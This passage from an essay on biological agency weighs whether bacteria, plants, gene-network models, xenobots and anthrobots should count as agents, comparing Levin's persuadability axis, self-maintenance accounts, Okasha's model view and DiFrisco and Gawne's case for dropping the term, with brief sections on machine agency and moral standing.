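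Still, explaining something sometimes does show that it was not what it seemed. Anyone who learns how a conjuror saws a woman in half also learns that she was not really cut. Dennett gives the example of déjà vu, which some people have taken for a memory of a past life. He suggests that a signal may reach the brain's familiarity detector by two routes, one slightly slower than the other. The slower signal then matches the trace that the faster one left a few milliseconds earlier, so the scene seems familiar. If that is right, the feeling is real but the person is not remembering a past life.

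A mechanism can count against a mental description when it shows that the behaviour has a different cause from the one the description implies, as with Loeb's caterpillars, which crawled towards light and away from food. The methyl groups in *E. coli* do not count against the claim that the bacterium keeps a record of the past, because they are that record. A critic who changes their mind on learning a mechanism may therefore have a good reason, and is not always shifting the standard to avoid the conclusion.

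### Good reasons for caution

People readily see purposes that are not there. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. A bacterium under a microscope is also a small moving shape, and some of its apparent purpose may come from the viewer. Critics therefore have a reason to distrust first impressions like the one Jennings had when he watched his amoeba hunting.

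People also make such mistakes about things that do not move. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that young children say rocks are pointed so that animals can scratch themselves on them. She and her colleagues later found that even professional physical scientists accept more false explanations of this kind when they have to answer quickly. Levin uses the word *teleophobia* for an unwarranted fear of attributing too much agency to things. Schaetzle and Hendlin (2021), in *Between Teleophilia and Teleophobia*, suggest *teleophilia* for the tendency to attribute goals. Kelemen's results suggest that teleophilia is common too, even among scientists.

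Biologists also have professional reasons for caution, including the failure of vitalism and the warning in Morgan's canon. Such caution can go too far. Schaetzle and Hendlin cite an interview in which the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr said he had ignored purposive activities in his early work because "it bothered me", a candid explanation but not an argument for ignoring them.

Schaetzle and Hendlin also describe a case in which it was reasonable to doubt an idea that turned out to be right. The zoologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals take on burdens and risks to advertise their quality. Richard Dawkins rejected this, partly because the biologist John Maynard Smith could not find a mathematical model in which it worked. When Alan Grafen found one, Dawkins changed his mind, but said he "was still right to have been sceptical in the first place". Someone who doubts that a tissue stores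 a target shape could say the same if an experiment later proved them wrong.

Some biologists may also worry that talk of purpose helps opponents of evolution, because it can suggest a designer. Mind Matters is a website of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Its article *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* criticises Levin and Dennett's essay, which compares a developing organism to a model car whose parts join up by themselves in a pot of boiling water. Its objection is that people had to design the car, so if cars do not arise by chance, there is no reason to believe that life did. But Levin and Dennett credit natural selection with designing organisms, and selection is not just chance, because it keeps the variations that work.

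The article does not use goals in cells as evidence for a designer. It rejects Levin and Dennett's view along with Darwinism, which it calls "indistinguishable from magic", but it still turns a claim about cells into an argument about evolution. Biologists who want to avoid that argument have a practical reason not to use the word "goal", but this is no reason to think that cells don't have goals.

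### Motives and evidence

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. Berent and Sansiveri avoid it by saying that they object to reasoning from dualism, but that people who reason this way may still reach correct conclusions. Whether cells have goals doesn't depend on whether Levin's critics are secretly dualists, or whether his supporters see purposes in cells for the same reason that Heider and Simmel's students saw them in triangles.

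Psychology can give us reason to put less weight on an intuition that has no argument behind it. Suppose someone denies that a cell remembers only because the idea sounds absurd once they know the chemistry. If knowing the chemistry makes human memory sound absurd too, that reaction is weak evidence about the cell. Likewise, the feeling that an amoeba is hungry is weak evidence if a cartoon triangle can produce the same feeling.

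Other arguments do not depend on such feelings. Burge can be right or wrong about perception regardless of what he tacitly associates with air, and Levin's results with flatworms need replication whether or not he is too fond of purposes. Another experiment is a better way to find out whether bacteria came off Gelber's wire than asking why Jensen doubted her work on *Paramecium*, even if he had a low opinion of protozoa before he read it.

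## Which systems without neurons should be called agents

A biologist who accepts the parity argument can no longer deny that a bacterium is an agent just because its behaviour has a mechanism. That reason would also exclude every other cell, plant and tissue. Other reasons, such as a system's inability to sense where it is going, may exclude some systems but not others, so researchers have to check each case. In a survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), Philip Ball discusses a film of a white blood cell chasing a bacterium. He thinks biologists should worry less about reading too much purpose into the chase and ask how agency might differ from one scale to another.

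The answer also depends on what the word "agent" is for. Levin grades every system by the methods that work to control it. Philosophers in the *autonomy tradition* reserve agency for organisms that maintain themselves. Okasha treats agency as a model that helps with some research questions but not others. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne would drop the term. We can compare these positions by applying them to *E. coli*, a plant, a computer model of a gene network, and the clusters of cells known as xenobots and anthrobots.

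### Making xenobots and anthrobots

To make the simplest xenobot, a researcher cuts a small piece of tissue called the *animal cap* from an early frog embryo. The piece develops into a ball of skin, and cilia on its surface drive it through the water at about the speed of a young tadpole. Nobody alters the cells' genes. *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023) also describes more elaborate designs. A computer simulated and rejected billions of body shapes, and Douglas Blackiston built some of the best by hand. Some of these used heart muscle to move.

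A xenobot cut halfway through with a scalpel closes the wound within 15 minutes, according to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*. In the IAI interview *Michael Levin*, Levin says that xenobots also respond to sound, unlike frog embryos.

An anthrobot starts as a single cell from an adult human airway. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues grew such cells in a gel for two weeks, and each multiplied into a hollow sphere with cilia on the inside (*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, 2023). The team then dissolved the gel and moved the spheres to a liquid where they had little to stick to. Within about a week the cilia faced outwards and many spheres could swim, though about half of the 2,281 spheres never moved. Anthrobots live for 45 to 60 days.

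An anthrobot's shape largely predicts how it moves. About 85 per cent of those that swam in straight lines belonged to a group with cilia all over, while 88 per cent of those that swam in circles belonged to a group with cilia bunched together. Bunched cilia would push harder on one side and so turn the body.

The team also let several anthrobots fuse into larger clumps and placed these across scratches in a layer of human neurons. In five of ten trials, the clump stayed in contact with both sides for three days. In all five, neurons grew across the gap under the clump but not elsewhere along the scratch. A piece of agarose gel didn't have this effect, so pressure alone is probably not the cause. Nobody knows the cause yet, but the clump might release a growth signal or give the neurons a surface to grow along.

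Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, compared gene activity in the spheres with that in the original airway cells. Of 22,518 gene transcripts, 8,992 had become significantly more or less common. But these spheres had only just left the gel and could not yet swim, so an ordinary airway culture grown in the same gel might show a similar change.

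### Grading systems by how to control them

Levin's *axis of persuadability* ranks systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* marks four points along it:

| System | How to change its behaviour | What one can leave to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuild or rewire it | Nothing |
| Thermostat | Change its set point | How to reach the set point |
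| Dog | Reward and punish it | How to store what it learns |
| Person | Give a good argument | How to revise their own plans and values |

Only experiments can show how much agency a system has. Someone who misjudges it may waste time reasoning with a thermostat or try to train a dog by adjusting its neurons. In his essay on living things and machines, Levin says mental and mechanical terms are both proposals for how to interact with a system.

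*E. coli* is more of an agent than a clock because a researcher can steer it with a chemical gradient, without altering its proteins directly. It is less of one than a dog because its record of past concentrations lasts only seconds and nobody has shown that rewards can train its chemotaxis. Plants also respond to signals, such as light from one side. One experiment appeared to show that peas can learn by association, but another researcher repeated it and did not get the same result.

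The gene network model could rank surprisingly high, because Pavlovian training worked on some simulated networks. But Levin also counts the knowledge and effort a method requires. Biswas and colleagues found which molecules to use by trying every combination in a complete model, and anyone with a complete model can change its equations directly. Training might be the better method for the same network inside a living cell, where rewiring is harder. The same network could therefore have two positions on the axis, depending on what the experimenter knows and can change. Levin accepts this, since he thinks estimates of intelligence always depend partly on the observer.

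So far, researchers have mostly changed what xenobots do by changing their shape or tissues, which puts them near the clock. Blackiston compares their cilia and muscles to windup toys. Sam Kriegman, who worked on the computer designs, says that a xenobot sometimes turns around or keeps returning to an object as if examining it, but that bundles of motors that sense nothing do the same when tipped into a new position. Levin ranks the cells higher than the machines engineers usually build, because the cells build the xenobot themselves and a researcher only has to free them from their neighbours' signals.

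One problem with the axis is that a method of control can fail because a system has firm goals of its own. A fanatic whom no argument can move is no less of an agent than someone who can be persuaded.

### Agency for self-maintaining organisms

The autonomy tradition ties agency, like goals, to self-maintenance. The philosopher Álvaro Moreno adds that organisms can change the conditions they live in, for example by moving somewhere else. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh proposed a similar definition in 2022. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own maintenance by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets.

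*E. coli* and plants qualify as agents. *E. coli* rebuilds its own enzymes and swims to better water, and a plant makes its own tissues and grows towards light. The gene network model doesn't qualify because a simulation doesn't maintain anything. The real genes in a cell would be part of an agent but not agents themselves.

Xenobots are harder to classify. They heal and survive in fresh water without food, but they do not feed themselves, and they can make new xenobots only if someone supplies loose cells. Blackiston says they are not organisms by any definition, while Levin calls them "proto-organisms". A xenobot that moves blindly would also not meet López-Díaz and Gershenson's requirement of anticipation, even if some of its cells did.

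López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that the autonomy tradition comes close to vitalism if it treats agency as a basic feature of life without explaining how agency arose from simpler matter. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets two requirements for a scientific account: it should show how agency fits among natural causes, and it should show that explanations need it. Self-maintenance meets the first requirement because biochemists can observe a cell replacing its parts. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because "agency" may not explain anything that "self-maintenance" does not.

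### Agency as a model

Okasha separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that treating them as agents is useful. For example, a biologist might say that a rat kills a malformed pup because she doesn't want to waste resources on it. This is a short way of explaining why natural selection favoured the behaviour, and it can be a good explanation even if the rat has no such thought.

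He also distinguishes four meanings of "agent":

- A *minimal* agent moves because of something inside it. A rat that reaches for a lever is acting, but a rat whose paw a scientist moves is not.
- An *intelligent* agent, as AI researchers use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.
- A *rational* agent, as economists use the term, chooses consistently, as if it were maximising something.
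- An *intentional* agent acts on beliefs and desires.

*E. coli* and plants are agents in the first two senses, but so is a thermostat. Xenobots are minimal agents, and would also be intelligent agents if their response to sound changes where they swim. A gene network model could count as an intelligent agent only if a change in the level of one molecule counts as sensing. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes the minimal and intentional senses as opposite ends of Okasha's range, so two biologists who agree on the facts about plants can easily disagree about whether a plant is an agent.

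The model is most useful for questions about evolution. It makes sense to treat *E. coli* as trying to find food, because selection favoured cells that found it. But selection never favoured some xenobots over others, so there is less reason to expect that treating one as a sensible agent would predict its behaviour.

### Dropping the term

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, think that biologists should stop using the word "agency" for organisms without complex nervous systems. In their view, goal-directedness is either adaptation, which natural selection explains, or the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which is probably rare. They think this leaves nothing in yeast or ferns for "agency" to explain.

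DiFrisco and Gawne give the example of a healing wound. Saying that it heals because the organism has the goal of healing does not predict when healing will go wrong, as happens in a tumour. To predict that, biologists have to study the signalling molecules and the feedback between them. DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that nobody can test whether "the whole organism" caused something, because any informative experiment changes a particular part or property. When a bacterium "chooses" between glucose and lactose, they would say that it switches between stable states, as some chemical mixtures do.

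By this policy, none of the four candidates is an agent. DiFrisco and Gawne object that calling these systems agents leads to no new experiments. They accept that people have both mechanisms and goals, so they are not repeating the argument that a mechanism rules out goals.

Sultan replies that the kind of agency she studies has physical causes and involves no conscious desire, and that its existence is a testable hypothesis. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball says DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target. He agrees that anyone who says neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency would need very good evidence.

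One part of DiFrisco and Gawne's argument seems too strict. They say researchers can establish a goal unrelated to fitness only by asking the subject, which would exclude every animal except humans. But the lamp experiments on plankton and the lever experiments on rats tested goals without asking the animals. DiFrisco and Gawne are more convincing when they challenge supporters to show what researchers can do with the idea of agency that they can't do better with existing ideas.

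### What the policies disagree about

The table extends each policy to cases that its defenders did not all discuss.

| Policy | *E. coli* | Plant | Gene network model | Xenobots and anthrobots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade by methods of control | Between thermostat and dog | Between thermostat and dog | Depends on whether training is the best method | Near the clock so far |
| Require self-maintenance | Agent | Agent | Not an agent | Doubtful |
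| Use agency as a model | Useful for evolutionary questions | Useful for evolutionary questions | Limited use | Limited use |
| Drop the term | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

The disagreement about *E. coli* is mostly about wording. DiFrisco and Gawne have few objections to theories of how cells maintain themselves, because they think those theories work without the word "agency". If Moreno replaced "agent" with "self-maintaining system that acts on its surroundings", his predictions about the bacterium would not change.

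The disagreement about xenobots, even among the people who make them, is partly about facts. If a xenobot could find its way back to a target after someone turned it around, Kriegman's comparison with blind motors would no longer describe it adequately. Levin's report that xenobots respond to sound is some evidence of such an ability, but only if the sound affects where they go and not just how fast their cilia beat.

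There is also a factual dispute about where goals come from. DiFrisco and Gawne identify a cell's goals with what selection favoured in the past, whereas Levin thinks cells can pursue shapes that selection never favoured. Healing could test this. A round xenobot becoming round again after a cut is weak evidence of a goal, because many sticky materials also settle into a ball. Kriegman says blindly adhering particles could account for the healing. Levin would have much better evidence if a xenobot sculpted into an unusual shape, such as one with four legs, regrew a missing leg.

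### Whether the word "agent" pays off

Levin often defends his approach by citing the experiments it led to. One test of how much credit the approach deserves is whether a biologist who didn't think of cells as agents could have designed those experiments.

Xenobots clearly could have been developed without the idea of basal cognition. Blackiston, who built them, says the data do not support claims that they have any degree of cognition, and he has removed his name from several articles that he thought misrepresented the results. Biologists had known for decades that tissue with cilia can swim, and the project's new ideas came largely from robotics. Similarly, Marsh and Beams did their electrical experiments on flatworms long before anyone spoke of basal cognition.

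Anthrobots are a more mixed case. Three other groups also developed ways to make airway spheres with cilia on the outside, which they used to study the lung. Gumuskaya and colleagues used ordinary cell biology to turn the cilia outwards, reasoning about how cells respond to the surrounding gel. Unlike the other groups, they then put the spheres on injured neurons, a situation airway cells would never normally meet. They were looking for surprising abilities, and they took the idea of a living bridge from ants that link their bodies to cross a gap, so an analogy with animal behaviour helped inspire the experiment. But the researchers put the clumps in place by hand, so the result does not show that anthrobots set out to build bridges.

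The gene networks are the best example of psychology suggesting an experiment. The idea of presenting two stimuli together and then one alone comes from Pavlov, and a modeller who thought only about stable states would have had little reason to try it. But the useful concept was *learning*, and it made no difference whether anyone considered the network an agent.

A list of successful experiments would not show that Levin's approach works better than others, since failed ideas are less likely to appear in print. A fairer comparison would give three teams the same unfamiliar system, such as anthrobots made from oviduct cells, and the same data, money and time. One team would think in terms of molecules, another in terms of feedback and set points, and the third in terms of goals and learning. Before any experiment, each team would predict what the cells would do and how to change it. Judges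 who did not know which team made each prediction would then score the results. The feedback team is important because looking beyond molecules may help even without mental language. The teams would need to repeat the contest on several systems, since one team might win the first by luck.

Levin has already invited readers to register predictions about what cells like those in xenobots will do, and registering them would be a good start. Practical benefits would also count, but in 2023 Kriegman wrote that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet.

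### Machines

Levin applies the same reasoning to engineered systems. He argues that following an algorithm does not rule out a mind in a machine, just as obeying the laws of chemistry does not rule one out in a person, and he sees no reason why only evolution could make minds. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reply that organisms have to find food, avoid being eaten and make their own components, and that any agency a machine seems to have comes from the people who built it. López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that the purpose of an ordinary artefact comes from outside, but they do not think this rules out agency in every possible machine. Their conclusion seems safer, because Soto and Sonnenschein's argument depends on what machines need and do, and engineers could change both.

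### Sentience and moral standing

*Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain. Calling something an agent under any of these policies describes what it does or how to deal with it, and leaves open whether it feels anything. Sultan separates agency from conscious desire. Levin thinks that sentience is fundamentally tied to pursuing goals, but he says that an outside observer can study only some aspects of sentience.

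Jon Mallatt and colleagues, whom Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims list among the sceptics of basal cognition, argued in 2021 that there is no good evidence of consciousness in plants. They said that electrical signals in plants serve immediate physiological functions and do not integrate information as a nervous system does. Even if peas could learn by association, this would not show that they are conscious, they argued, because such learning does not require consciousness. They proposed two better signs of consciousness, both present in some animals and absent in plants: an advanced ability to learn from reward and punishment, and maps of the outside world within the body. In 2024 Mallatt joined David Robinson and others in rejecting the theory that all cells are conscious, again for lack of evidence.

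A defender of plant sentience could answer that both signs come from studying animals, and that a very different kind of organism might feel things without showing either. That is possible, but it is no reason to think that plants feel anything.

A being has *moral standing* if its interests matter for its own sake. Levin hopes that xenobots and other unfamiliar beings will lead people to look past what something is made of and how it came to exist, and to base moral concern on deeper qualities such as agency and intelligence. The parity argument supports the first half of this, because people matter even though they are made of ordinary chemicals, but it does not show that agency is what matters. A surgical patient who is paralysed but awake can feel pain while unable to act, and nobody would say that this pain matters less.

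If moral standing depends on sentience, then *E. coli* can be an agent without anyone having duties towards it. Some ethicists think instead that any living thing that can do well or badly deserves some consideration. On that view, self-maintenance is relevant, and plants and bacteria count whether or not they feel anything. This is a claim about value, which experiments on chemotaxis can't establish.

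Experiments could still show whether xenobots have any of the signs Mallatt and colleagues look for. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* describes xenobots' capacity to learn as unknown and recommends testing it with the methods psychologists use on animals. If a xenobot learned a new way of moving to get a reward or avoid harm, that would be a better reason for moral concern than its ability to swim.
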